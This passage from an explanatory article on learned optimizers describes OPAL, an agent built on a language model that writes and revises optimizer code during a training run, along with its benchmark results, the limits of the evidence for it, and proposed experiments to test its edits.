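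Why the network outputs these weights remains unexplained. The network is a Transformer whose only memory is the stored gradients, so it is a static function like Celo2's, but far larger. For each slot, it receives six summary statistics and a histogram of 112 numbers. One could start by varying one statistic at a time, such as the size of the gradients, and recording how the weights change.

### An agent that rewrites the optimizer

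OPAL has the most readable update rule of these optimizers, because the rule is ordinary program code. In *Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2026), an agent based on the language model Claude Opus 5.5 supervises a single training run. The agent writes one program that measures how training is going and another that performs the updates, and it revises both during the run. The agent was not meta-trained for this job, so OPAL isn't a learned optimizer in the same sense as the others.

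On an image generator, OPAL made about 100 decisions and improved the usual error score from 2.18 under the official recipe to 1.83. The agent cost $6.42, on top of about $510 of computing. On a language model for Amharic, OPAL improved the official recipe's score from 83.48 to 81.11 bits per sentence, where lower is better. A sweep over fixed learning rates reached 80.89, and OPAL reached 80.73 when it started from the sweep's best setting. Ordinary tuning could therefore have produced part of OPAL's gain on Amharic.

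The log records every change and the agent's stated reason for it, so no one has to infer these mechanisms from eigenvalues. In one run, the agent halved the learning rate of a single component because successive gradients there pointed in partly opposite directions, a sign of overshooting. In another, it found that rounding would erase a growing share of the updates to one matrix, so it switched that matrix to higher precision.

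The agent's stated reason for a change is not evidence that the change helped, or even that the reason led to it. At one point, the agent wrote that its previous explanation "was wrong" and raised the learning rates again. Some decisions have better support, because the agent sometimes alternated between two learning rates for a few hundred steps each and kept the one under which the loss fell faster.

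Bai and colleagues note that their training curves reflect whole runs and don't isolate the effect of each edit. They also ran most experiments only once. The best evidence that the agent learns from events comes from an image-classification run. They inserted four stretches of random images and labels into it without telling the agent. The first two stretches lowered test accuracy by 50 and 66 points. The agent then wrote and tuned a filter for batches with unusually high losses. The third stretch lowered accuracy by 12 points, and the fourth didn't lower it at all. The baselines with gradient clipping lost at least 28 points each time.

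All the edits are code, so they are easy to test. One could save the run just before an edit, continue it with and without the change, and repeat this with several random seeds. This would identify the edits worth explaining, though explaining why even a short rule works may require a theory, as it did for Lion.

A second experiment would replay all the edits, at the same steps, in a new run without the agent. If the new run did as well as the original, OPAL would have found a good fixed recipe, which people could study like any other schedule. If it did worse, the agent's reactions to the original run would matter, and the log of edits wouldn't be enough to explain OPAL's performance. Explaining it would also require understanding how the agent decides what to change, which depends on a language model far larger than any of the learned optimizers.
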